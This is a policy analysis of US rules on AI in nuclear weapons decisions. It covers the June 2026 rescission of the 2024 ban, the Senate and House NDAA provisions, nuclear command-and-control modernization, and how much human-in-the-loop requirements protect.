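On 5 June 2026, two weeks after the Review Conference ended, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum almost certainly cancelled the strongest version of the pledge, an October 2024 rule that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Five days later, a Senate committee finished work on a bill that would put a narrower rule into law.

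### The end of the 2024 ban

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". Biden signed Memorandum 25 in October 2024, but the nuclear ban was in a framework that his White House released alongside it, and Trump did not name that framework.

"Associated guidance" almost certainly includes the framework, since Biden ordered it in his memorandum. Trump also complained that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" on the adoption of AI, and the framework contained most of the rules he could have had in mind. A lawyer could argue that the framework was a separate document because the Deputies Committee could amend it without the president, but that argument is weak.

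The public text contains no replacement for the ban. In it, Trump did not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear command, or use the phrase "human in the loop". He used the words "human oversight" once, when he complained that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for it.

A few passages in the memorandum relate indirectly to human control of nuclear weapons. Trump ordered that autonomous weapons policy respect the chain of command, which he defined as a "properly designated succession of individuals". If only individuals can belong to the chain, a machine cannot give orders as part of it. But software could still write an order that an officer approves, or pass it from one officer to the next.

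Trump also required military AI to be controllable, which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That describes a human on the loop, which is a reasonable standard for a logistics program but a poor one for a nuclear launch, because nobody can recall a launched missile.

The best argument that some binding rule survives is that Trump, in another passage, required AI systems to comply with "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". The pledge is a government policy that the administration had restated that spring, so a Pentagon official could read the memorandum as an order to keep it. But that order would last only as long as the policy did. Under the 2024 framework, the Pentagon had to obey the ban whether or not anyone had recently repeated the pledge.

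Trump's memorandum includes new language on some of the framework's other subjects, barring the use of AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The administration wrote no replacement for the nuclear clause.

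There is no evidence that anyone set out to delete that clause. The memorandum is mostly about getting the newest models quickly from several suppliers and removing obstacles to their use. A month earlier, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The drafters may have cancelled Biden's rules as a package without considering the last item on the list, or they may have thought the pledge made it unnecessary. One line was enough to end Biden's rules, which had lasted more than 16 months into Trump's term.

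Trump called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" and a new government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, by 3 September. Either document could contain a clause about nuclear weapons, and the annex would be the natural place for one, but neither is known to do so. The rescission took effect at once, leaving a gap of up to three months between the old rules and the new ones. The Pentagon's internal rules may have filled some of that gap, since Trump told agencies to revise theirs only after the new guidance came out. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

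The memorandum's rules on contracts also bear on the pledge. Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, with exceptions of up to a year. These rules look like a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An AI company could still ask for a contract term forbidding nuclear uses of its models, but agencies are under orders not to give suppliers a veto.

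### The bills of 2026

Congress had added little on the subject since section 1638, the December 2024 provision on positive human actions. Trump signed the next defence policy act, the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, on 18 December 2025. Congress added more than $2 billion to his request for expanded funding of nuclear modernization and strategic missile defence, according to Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026). The act appears to contain no new rule on AI and nuclear launch, though the evidence is indirect. The Arms Control Association's list of American commitments has no entry for the act, and Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 draft as its first attempt at regulation of this kind.

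Several senators, nearly all Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the spring and early summer of 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the bills to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy. On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the department had then punished Anthropic for refusing. Most of the bills were about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Nuclear launch was a secondary subject, as it had been in the 2022 posture review.

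Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), an early bill on the subject, would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to launch or detonate one. This restores an idea from the failed 2023 bill.

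Read literally, her ban covers the steps before and after the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the decision itself. She addressed that decision elsewhere, in a statement of policy that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions about the use of force. A policy statement is weaker than a prohibition, although the "may not" in this one is stronger than the "should not" in section 1638.

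The nuclear ban has no waiver, whereas Gillibrand's proposal would let the Pentagon ask Congress to approve a particular autonomous weapons system through a joint resolution naming it. The Pentagon could still use AI to defend weapons systems and military networks, including the nuclear command system, against cyberattack.

The drafting is oddly inconsistent. Gillibrand put nuclear target selection and launch on a list of "high-consequence" uses, which an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs could approve after testing and legal review. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Three sections later, she banned the same two uses outright. The ban should take precedence, because a procedure for approving risky uses does not legalize a forbidden one. Still, a lawyer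 looking for a way around the ban would start with that list, and a committee would probably have fixed the inconsistency.

The bill would also require each high-consequence system to have an accountable person, or a chain of them, trained in how the system fails. They would need "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it and access, "to the extent technically feasible", to the information needed to understand its important recommendations. The Pentagon's 2022 pledge did not specify any of these requirements. An officer who merely passed on a machine's assessment would not meet Gillibrand's standard.

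It is less clear whether the standard would apply to software that assesses a missile warning. Gillibrand named nuclear command, control and communications as an example when she defined high-consequence AI, but left it off the list of categories that the defence secretary must designate. The secretary would probably make the final decision.

### The clause in the Senate's defence bill

The proposal with a real chance of becoming law was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Democrats Jack Reed, the ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on defence appropriations, introduced it on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted the text into the committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June. The chairman, Roger Wicker, reported the bill to the Senate as S. 4784 on 15 June.

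According to Liang, the draft prohibits using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". He calls the prohibition categorical, which suggests it has no waiver.

The committee's wording is close to what the National Security Commission on AI proposed in 2021 and what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, so it is narrower than the 2022 pledge. It takes "initiate" from the pledge but leaves out "terminate". It usefully adds "detonation", which covers gravity bombs, since bombers drop them rather than launch them. Because it also refers to autonomy, it would probably cover an automatic launch switch built from simple electronics, which might escape Gillibrand's ban because that ban applies only to AI.

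The committee left out nuclear targeting, perhaps deliberately. In a separate section, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), it told large AI contractors to report a long list of security incidents and worrying model behaviour, including "unauthorized autonomous action". Parts of that list match Gillibrand's bill word for word. Both could come from a third text, but more likely the committee's staff had her bill, or an early draft of it, and chose which parts to use.

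The draft sets much looser rules for conventional weapons. The Pentagon would have to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its own directive, and build systems that operators can supervise and stop. These requirements largely describe a human *on* the loop. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft therefore encourages autonomous weapons in general but makes an exception for the decision to use nuclear ones, the position the commission took five years earlier. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill doesn't specify this exception and mentions only "prohibited uses".

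Liang writes that the House text tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but with less detail and more deference to the department. He does not describe any ban in the House text on AI in a launch decision.

| Text | What it restricts | How firmly | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, October 2024 | Using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Bound the agencies, with no waiver | Almost certainly rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
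| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI "should not compromise" positive human actions in carrying out an order | Law, but without a prohibition | In force |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Using AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a launch or detonation | Would bind the Pentagon, with no waiver | Introduced, with no known vote |
| Senate committee's NDAA, June 2026 | Using AI or autonomy for a decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Would prohibit the use, apparently with no waiver | Not known to have become law |
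| House committee's NDAA, June 2026 | No launch ban reported; the Pentagon would update its own directive | Leaves most of the content to the Pentagon | Not known to have become law |

### An unfinished bill

There is no known recorded vote on the launch clause itself. The clause was part of the Senate bill's base text, so no senator had to propose it as an amendment. That made it easy to adopt but left it unclear how many senators would defend it in a negotiation.

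The House committee approved its bill in the first week of June. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the approval followed "politically charged debates" about the Iran war and other matters. Roll Call expected the full House to take up the bill before the July recess, and the committee set up a public tracker for floor amendments. The Senate was slower, and on 23 July senators withdrew a motion to begin considering S. 4784, according to the legislation database BillTrack50.

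The two committees seem to have spent the autumn settling the final text. On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its views on the bill to the chairmen and ranking members of both committees in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In November, Senate appropriators still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the act as "almost done" in a review of the group's own recommendations.

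As of early December there is no sign that Congress has passed a final version. That is not unusual, since the previous two acts became law on 23 and 18 December.

The negotiators could keep the launch clause, soften it or drop it. In June, Liang thought that the Senate's whole package on autonomous weapons and AI faced "an uncertain path". The launch clause may have better prospects than the rest, because it requires only what the Pentagon says it already does. The White House is not known to have objected to it. But Congress has settled for weaker language before, when it did not enact the 2023 bill and then adopted section 1638.

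### Whether a statute is worth having

The June memorandum is the best argument for a law because it showed that Trump could end a binding order in one sentence, without having to give a reason or tell Congress. Only Congress could repeal a statute. The Coons–Reed bill would amend Title 10, so if the final act does the same, Congress would not have to renew the ban each year.

A law would also reach people whom diplomatic statements do not. An engineer writing requirements for a new command system has to follow the US Code but may never have heard of a report to an NPT conference. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon, which gives Congress more reason than usual to want the pledge written into law.

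The Senate clause would also have a modest diplomatic benefit. It would come close to one promise that the UN General Assembly requested in 2025, that command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Other governments would know that a future president would have to change or break a public law to let a machine make the decision, though they would be no better able to inspect American systems.

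The argument that the law is redundant is that Congress would be outlawing something nobody wants to do. The president alone can order a strike, and the administration has repeatedly promised to keep a human in the loop.

That is true, but it is a weaker argument against a rule that imposes little burden, and a ban is easiest to pass while no programme needs to do what it prohibits.

A more serious worry is that the ban could weaken the broader pledge. If Congress bans AI only from the decision itself, Pentagon lawyers could infer that lawmakers chose not to restrict it elsewhere, including in warnings, options and the transmission of orders. The omission of targeting, right after Gillibrand had proposed including it, would support that reading. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that the ban does not limit any other requirement for human control.

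A White House could argue that Congress may not dictate how a commander in chief reaches or carries out a decision, but that would be a strange objection to the Senate clause, which protects the president's sole authority by barring machines from deciding. The clause would constrain a president in only one plausible case. A president who feared a surprise attack on Washington might want to arrange in advance for an automatic system to retaliate, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The clause would seem to prohibit that, unless lawyers argued that the president had already made the decision by switching the system on.

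The objection is stronger against Gillibrand's ban on targeting. A president in a crisis may want an option that is not in the black book, and software might help planners build it in time. The bill uses the general definition of AI in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. That definition is so broad that it may cover ordinary planning software, some of which STRATCOM may already use. The bill also does not specify how much computer help counts as "selection".

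Congress sometimes regulates nuclear forces in detail. Under the same Senate committee bill, the Pentagon could not spend money during fiscal year 2027 to reduce "the responsiveness or alert level" of land-based missiles, or "otherwise take any action" towards doing so. This makes it hard to argue that a rule about machines intrudes on the president's authority while a rule about alert levels does not. Keeping the missiles at their current alert level would also preserve the short deadline that makes automation tempting.

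Enforcement would remain a problem with either text. Gillibrand's text would require notifications and an annual briefing to Congress, but it would not cut off funds or set a penalty. The committee's text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous systems work as expected, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. Liang notes that the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

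### A classified nuclear strategy

The administration also has not finished the nuclear strategy review that Elbridge Colby is leading at the Pentagon in place of a formal posture review. The review is classified, but officials previewed it in August 2026 and emphasized limited options, meaning strikes with a few weapons that a president could order without starting an all-out exchange. No public information about the review is known to address human control or the use of AI in a nuclear decision.

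Congress is moving in the same direction on weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that the Senate committee recommended authorizing two new theatre (regional-use) nuclear weapons, one launched from the surface and one from the air. Neither the Pentagon nor the Department of Energy had asked for money for them.

An emphasis on limited options would make the gaps in the pledge matter more, even if the review never mentions the pledge. Planners can prepare a massive retaliatory strike years in advance, but a small strike has to fit the crisis, so they have to do more of the targeting while the president waits. Software could save the most time during this targeting. Unlike the Senate clause, Gillibrand's bill would restrict AI at this stage.

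The Senate clause has one advantage over the pledge. In a limited nuclear war, it would probably cover every strike, since each needs a decision to launch, while the pledge may cover only the first.

The public may learn a little more if the review leads to new presidential guidance on nuclear employment. The administration would then have to give Congress an unclassified description of the guidance, and could restate the pledge there.

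## AI in the rebuilding of nuclear command and control

While Congress considers new rules for AI in nuclear decisions, the Pentagon is replacing much of the network those rules would cover. STRATCOM's commanders have said since 2024 that they want AI in the new network, mainly to process data and prepare options for people. There is much less public evidence of actual AI systems. One commander told a conference that decision-support tools were in development, and other officers have proposed several more uses. The best-documented programmes buy satellites, aircraft and data-processing software that may or may not involve AI.

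### Why the Pentagon is replacing the network

Much of the equipment is old. According to the Congressional Research Service, the E-4B flying command post is a converted Boeing 747 derived from a version that the Air Force received in the 1970s. In 1989, the Navy received the first of the aircraft that relay orders to its submarines. The military's Milstar communications satellites are a 1980s design. The military did not finish moving off them until 2025, according to Gebara (2026) in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*. Gebara, the Air Force general responsible for nuclear integration, told Congress that the country must modernize promptly or face "capability shortfalls".

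*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a network designed in the 1960s for a different war now has to survive Chinese and Russian weapons built to attack satellites. Many of its parts are analogue, and the Pentagon is only now replacing them with digital ones. Digital equipment should make the network faster and help its parts work together, but it also gives attackers new ways in, through software, suppliers and radio signals. Hays thinks AI offers both the greatest opportunities and the greatest challenges of the rebuilding. Replacing the old equipment makes AI possible in places where it was not before, because software cannot analyse data that nobody has digitized.

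Gebara counts more than 150 systems in the network, while the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250, presumably because the two counts use different definitions of a system. The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, manages about three quarters of the systems Gebara counts. STRATCOM has been the lead command for the network since 2018, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still split among other organizations. The STRATCOM commander, who makes public promises about AI and human control, therefore does not buy most of the software.

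### Costs and schedules

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that nuclear command, control, communications and early warning will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Of that, $79 billion would pay for modernization and the rest for operating and maintaining the systems. (The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* gives $154 billion as the cost of the replacement, nearly double the modernization figure.) About half of the projected total, $78 billion, would go to early warning.

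The total is $37 billion higher than the office's estimate two years earlier. Several aircraft and satellite programmes have moved into more expensive phases, and the Space Force has firmed up plans for many more warning satellites in lower orbits.

The actual cost will probably be higher. The office based its projection on plans from March 2024 and assumed that each programme would stay on budget. It expects overruns of $129 billion across all US nuclear forces but does not give the command network's share. It also counted only half the cost of the satellites in low orbit, because they serve missile defence too.

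Sentinel, the new land-based missile, comes with new command equipment for 450 silos and 45 launch control centres, and fibre-optic cable to connect them. The Congressional Budget Office lists all of this under missiles rather than command and control. In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for Sentinel to $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81 percent above the original figure. Most of the recent growth came from the silos, the launch centres and the changeover from the old missile. Gebara expects the first Sentinels to be ready in the early 2030s.

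The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy have both had problems with nuclear modernization. According to Defense Daily's *GAO*, the office's annual review of weapons programmes found that several nuclear programmes were advancing through development and testing, but that Sentinel had serious problems with cost, schedule and design. The Congressional Research Service says the June 2025 edition of that review pointed to possible delays and overruns in some command systems. GAO has also recommended that the Pentagon give Congress more information on what some of these systems cost and when they will be ready.

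Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the administration wanted a combined $71 billion for nuclear forces and their command network in fiscal year 2027, according to the War Department. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) itemises the main command programmes.

| Programme | Purpose | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit | Detect missile launches by their heat | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
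| Evolved Strategic Satcom | Hardened satellite links to nuclear forces | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| E-4C | Airborne command post for the president and senior officials | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| E-130J | Relays orders to missile submarines | $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion |

Hanscom Air Force Base's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* lists $6.8 billion for missile warning and tracking, an increase of $2.9 billion, and $6.7 billion for satellite communications. Both sums cover systems that also serve conventional forces.

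The administration requested no money for two warning satellites that would have watched the far north from polar orbit. It may be relying instead on the satellites planned for lower orbits. In 2024 the Air Force's head of space acquisition called the new high-orbit satellites a "bridge" to a larger network in low and medium orbits. A larger network will produce far more data than a few satellites, which is one reason to expect more automation on the ground.

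Sierra Nevada Corporation, the contractor for the new E-4C, has bought five aircraft to convert and began testing the first in August 2025. Under the $13 billion programme, the Air Force expects the first finished aircraft to arrive at its base in Nebraska in the early 2030s.

The Navy's E-6B is harder to replace because it does two jobs. It relays orders to submarines, and it can launch land-based missiles from the air if an attack has destroyed the launch centres on the ground. The E-130J will take over only the submarine job. In November 2025 the Pentagon gave the launch job to the Air Force, which is still working out what it needs. The Navy plans to keep the E-6B flying until fiscal year 2038, so the Air Force has about 12 years to design, buy and test a successor.

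Bombers will depend on the same strategic communications satellites as the rest of the force. The B-52s, which the Air Force wants to fly past 2050, will get new communications equipment, engines and radar.

### A missile warning in the rebuilt network

The Space Force is building a ground system called FORGE to process data from both its current missile-warning satellites and their replacements. FORGE turns raw infrared readings, such as the heat of a rocket engine, into reports that a warning crew can use. Space Operations Command (2025) accepted a second instalment of the system for use on 23 September 2025, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and credited it with improving the speed, accuracy and cyber-resilience of missile warning. In April that year, Space Systems Command (2025) had awarded the company SciTec a $259 million contract for further processing software. Space Systems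 Command expects FORGE to be supporting the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock warning watch by early 2027.

New automated processing is already in use, and there is funding for more. It is unclear whether any of it is AI, because greater speed and accuracy could come from machine learning or from better conventional software. For the pledge, this distinction matters less than what the software does, because any software that selects which heat signals get attention helps to inform the president.

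The next system checks satellite warnings against radar data and also draws on sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The Pentagon upgrades the system periodically, but there is no confirmed use of AI in it.

Admiral Richard Correll, who heads STRATCOM, says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI can help intelligence analysts by flagging signs of change long before a person would notice them, which would give leaders more warning. He is describing the days or weeks before an attack, when a rival might be moving missiles or dispersing submarines. Judging within minutes whether a missile is already in flight is a different task, although a president would hear the results of both. Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that faster detection could give a president more time to consider riding out an attack before responding. He was describing a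 possible use of AI, not a programme he knew of.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the greater danger comes before any launch. According to the article, the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict when an enemy will launch and identify what the United States could attack or sabotage to prevent it. The Pentagon calls such operations "left of launch", a term the article traces to a 2014 memo on missile defence. The memo shows that the Pentagon wanted to stop missiles before launch, but it is not evidence about AI. If the article is right about current systems, the pledge would largely not cover them, because a cyberattack or conventional strike on a missile site is not a use of nuclear weapons, even when it could provoke a nuclear response.

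If the warning looks real, STRATCOM has to brief the president on options. Its planners already use software for this. The U.S. Air Force's *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network*, a budget document for fiscal year 2020, describes a upgrade costing about $157 million through 2024 to a planning system that develops both nuclear and conventional attack options. The Air Force has since merged that programme with another. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System*, an entry in a government spending database, describes the merged programme as a way to estimate the consequences of strikes and to plan them, including in a crisis. The Air Force asked for only $6.4 million in fiscal year 2026 to buy equipment and software for it, but research money usually comes from a separate account.

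The best evidence of AI work anywhere in the nuclear command and control chain is an October 2024 speech by General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM. He said that "we are also developing" AI-enabled tools to support decisions, as quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He described the tools as "human-led" and meant for complex situations with little time. He did not link them to a particular programme, so it is unclear whether they belong to the Air Force's planning system. It is also unclear whether STRATCOM has begun using them.

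A month later Cotton said he wanted such tools to let him promise a president who asked for something new that options would be ready in "a couple of minutes" rather than "a couple of hours". Software could plausibly save that much time on matching weapons to targets, but it would not speed up the legal and planning reviews of a new option. To answer in minutes, STRATCOM would have to shorten those reviews, do them in advance or hand part of them to software too.

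Once the president has made a decision, the order has to reach the crews. In March 2025 Major General Ty Neuman, who was responsible for plans and requirements at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and missiles, told a conference that AI should find the fastest and most secure path from the decision-maker "to the shooter". He said a human operator could not do this because there would be too many signals and no way of knowing which links an enemy had compromised.

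If he is right, a person could not usefully approve the software's choice of route either. Neuman still insisted on a human in the loop, but that person's job was to check that the data in transit are correct. This limited role may be enough, because the message carries codes that prove it is genuine, so routing software could delay or lose an order but could not forge one by itself. A delayed or lost order would threaten the "always" half of the always/never demand.

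There is no known contract for Neuman's proposal, but the Air Force has a research programme that could pay for a prototype. According to HigherGov's *NC3 Advanced Concepts*, the programme develops and tests next-generation command systems and looks for new technology to add to them. That scope is broad enough to include AI but does not require it.

AI might also keep the network running between crises. Colonel Ryan Rose, a Space Force officer on the same panel as Neuman, suggested using it to predict when equipment will fail and to find patterns in cybersecurity data. These are the least controversial ideas, and the military already uses AI for maintenance and logistics elsewhere. Network defence also fits with Congress's legal requirement that the Pentagon assess the network's resistance to cyberattack every year. Gebara says the Air Force is adding advanced cybersecurity to all its new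 nuclear command systems, but he does not mention using AI for this.

Even maintenance software can affect a decision, however. If it predicted that a radar was about to fail, a warning team might give less weight to the radar's readings. Defensive software that automatically disconnected a suspicious communications link could also cut off a commander. Whether such uses count as "informing" or "executing" depends on how they work in a crisis, which budget categories don't show.

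| Step | Possible use of AI | What the public record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Processing sensor data | Picking out launches from satellite data | New software in use and funded, with AI unconfirmed |
| Assessing the threat | Flagging signs of an attack, combining sensor reports | Correll has described AI for intelligence analysis, but there is no confirmed use in attack assessment |
| Drafting options | Preparing and comparing strike plans | Tools in development in 2024, according to Cotton |
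| Routing messages | Choosing a fast and secure path for an order | Neuman's proposal in 2025 |
| Maintenance and network defence | Predicting failures, finding intrusions | Rose's proposal in 2025, with similar uses elsewhere in the military |

### What STRATCOM wants AI for

STRATCOM mostly describes AI as a way to save time. Cotton complained of terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor" because his staff could not process them. He wanted AI to help with intelligence and surveillance reports and with tracking the status of his own forces. He also promised that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one in *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

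The most formal statement is Cotton's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025, which Hays quotes. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He also wrote that STRATCOM needed data scientists and better computing platforms, and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Since he described a gap still to be bridged, the network probably had little AI in early 2025.

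Cotton then repeated the 2022 pledge in full, including the phrases "in all cases" and "all actions critical to". This was the earliest known restatement under Trump, two months into his term and almost seven months before American diplomats repeated the pledge at the United Nations. It also came before Mexico began consulting on its UN resolution, so a lack of recent American statements does not explain why the resolution left out most of the pledge.

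Correll, his successor, has taken the same position. He told his command to use data for "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He has since said that AI could support decisions and run war games that quickly model possible missions, but would not replace people in key decisions. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized nuclear command and control. He was listing several concurrent efforts, so he did not necessarily mean that the AI was going into the nuclear network.

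These limits all concern who makes the decision. Cotton said AI must never make decisions "for us", and Gebara told the March 2025 conference that the human who decides will always be the president. Neither explained how much of the information behind a decision may come from AI, or whether a president would know which parts did. Cotton's testimony includes the pledge's promise about "informing" decisions, but the promise has no detail that a programme manager could turn into a requirement. TWZ summed up the panel's position as wanting humans in "or at least on" the loop, a looser standard than the pledge's.

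The case for using AI anyway is mostly about competition. Neuman said that the United States would "lose" if it did not consider AI. He did not explain how slower planning would make a country lose when its submarines can retaliate days after an attack. His argument is more convincing for communications, where an enemy that can jam or hack links faster than operators can reroute messages might stop an order from getting through.

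### AI that arrives through shared systems

AI could also influence a nuclear decision even if nobody in a nuclear programme had chosen to use it. The Pentagon uses many of the same sensors, networks and planning tools for nuclear and other missions, so an office that adds AI to one of them for a non-nuclear mission may change the information officers see in a nuclear one.

In the closest documented case, TWZ reports that the military already uses AI to help monitor domestic airspace and process intelligence. NORAD both monitors the airspace over North America and assesses missile warnings, but there is no evidence that the airspace tools play any part in assessing missile attacks.

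Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence for the whole country, would create a much stronger connection. Some of the radars that warn of a nuclear attack already serve missile defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* puts the dedicated Golden Dome fund for fiscal year 2027 at $17.5 billion, and reports more money for the project in the services' own budgets, including for the Space Force's missile-warning satellites. Liang gives $17.9 billion and says that almost all of it depends on a separate budget bill that Congress may not pass. The fund's priorities include interceptors in space, satellites to track missiles, and work to integrate the parts.

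US missile defence policy used to rely on nuclear deterrence against large attacks by countries such as Russia and China. According to Liang, Congress removed that language in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 and made a national missile shield the policy. Golden Dome would therefore have to defend against the same attacks that could lead a president to order a nuclear strike.

Some of the planned interceptors are meant to hit missiles during the few minutes when their engines are still burning. The software directing them would have to identify a missile and predict its path almost immediately, so there would be strong pressure to automate the judgement, perhaps with AI. The Pentagon has at least considered this, since Emil Michael asked Anthropic a hypothetical question about using an AI model to help stop a missile attack.

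The officers who brief the president would probably see such a model's results too, although its buyers intended it only for shooting down missiles. The model could also weaken the requirement for two independent sources. If one model combines infrared and radar data before anyone sees them, an error in the model can affect both, so neither can be used to check the other.

This scenario is an inference. The shared satellites and radars and the plan for interceptors are documented, but it is not publicly known how Golden Dome's software will classify missiles or whether its results will go to the officers who brief the president.

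The current strategic satellites also carry both nuclear and conventional communications. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command networks and want to use more commercial systems. Hays writes that the nuclear network must also fit with CJADC2, a larger project to connect the sensors and forces of all the services, and warns that nuclear safety and control must not become a lower priority in the process. If the Pentagon adopted AI to route messages across that larger network, the AI could end up routing nuclear orders too, without anyone having approved Neuman's proposal.

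AI may enter nuclear command and control most easily through planning. The budget document from fiscal year 2020 shows one system producing nuclear and conventional options, and Cotton said in October 2024 that AI would help to integrate the two kinds of forces. As an example, Vaddi told ChinaTalk that if a conventional weapon already circling in the region could destroy a mobile missile launcher, planners would not need to reserve a nuclear weapon for it. An AI tool that planned only conventional strikes would then help determine which nuclear strikes remained on the list. That might well reduce the number of nuclear weapons a president would use, which Vaddi considers a benefit.

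AI could also enter nuclear command through general-purpose models. An officer at STRATCOM with access to one of the commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks could use it to summarize intelligence or draft part of a briefing, as people in other offices do. Because no nuclear programme would have bought the model, it might not appear in any budget for nuclear command.

The 2022 pledge covers all of these cases in principle, because it applies to actions critical to informing the president, regardless of who bought the software. But someone has to notice that a tool has begun to perform such an action. Managers of missile defence or logistics programmes have little reason to think of their software as part of a nuclear decision, and the Senate's proposed launch ban would not require them to check.

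### How much is secret

Outsiders can see the names of most large programmes, their approximate costs, and some of the contractors and dates. It is much harder to find out what the warning software treats as a launch, how often it is wrong, and which tools STRATCOM's planners use. Vaddi called the way each country integrates AI into its military "obviously a well-kept secret". The Pentagon has not given line-by-line details for the Golden Dome fund. Nobody outside the government can estimate what share of the work on AI in nuclear command is classified.

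Because of the secrecy, the lack of a publicly confirmed AI system in the warning chain is weak evidence that none exists, and officers' speeches are a poor guide to what the military has built. An officer who wants money or talent for AI has reason to exaggerate how advanced the plans are. Cotton's 2025 testimony is more useful than most because he admitted to a gap. But it is 20 months old, and both the models and the Pentagon's access to them have improved a great deal since.

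Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to assess the budget for maintaining and modernizing the nuclear command network every year. Congress could find out where AI is used by requiring the same assessment to list each use in the network and in the shared systems that feed it, with the details in a classified annex.

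## How much protection a human in the loop gives

Three imaginary systems make it easier to see what the pledge requires of AI in the nuclear network. A *warning classifier* reads satellite and radar data and estimates the probability that missiles are on their way. An *option drafter* picks targets, matches weapons to them and ranks the resulting strikes for the president. An *automatic launcher* sends a launch order when it calculates that an attack has begun, without any person having to act.

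### Three systems against the official texts

Most of the official texts are not legally binding, so "forbids" in this table often means only that using the system would break a political promise.

| Text | Warning classifier | Option drafter | Automatic launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Permits, with a human in the loop for critical actions | Permits, on the same condition | Forbids |
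| Biden–Xi sentence, 2024 | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| White House framework, 2024 (almost certainly rescinded) | Permitted, with a human in the loop and testing that officials could waive | Permitted, on the same conditions | Forbade |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Permits and encourages | Permits and encourages | Discourages, without a ban |
| National report, 2026 | Permits, with a human somewhere in the informing stage | Permits, on the same condition | Forbids |
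| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Permits, if people can monitor and correct it | Permits, on the same condition | No nuclear rule, but autonomous weapons policy must respect a human chain of command |
| Senate launch clause, 2026 (not known to be law) | Permits | Permits | Would forbid |

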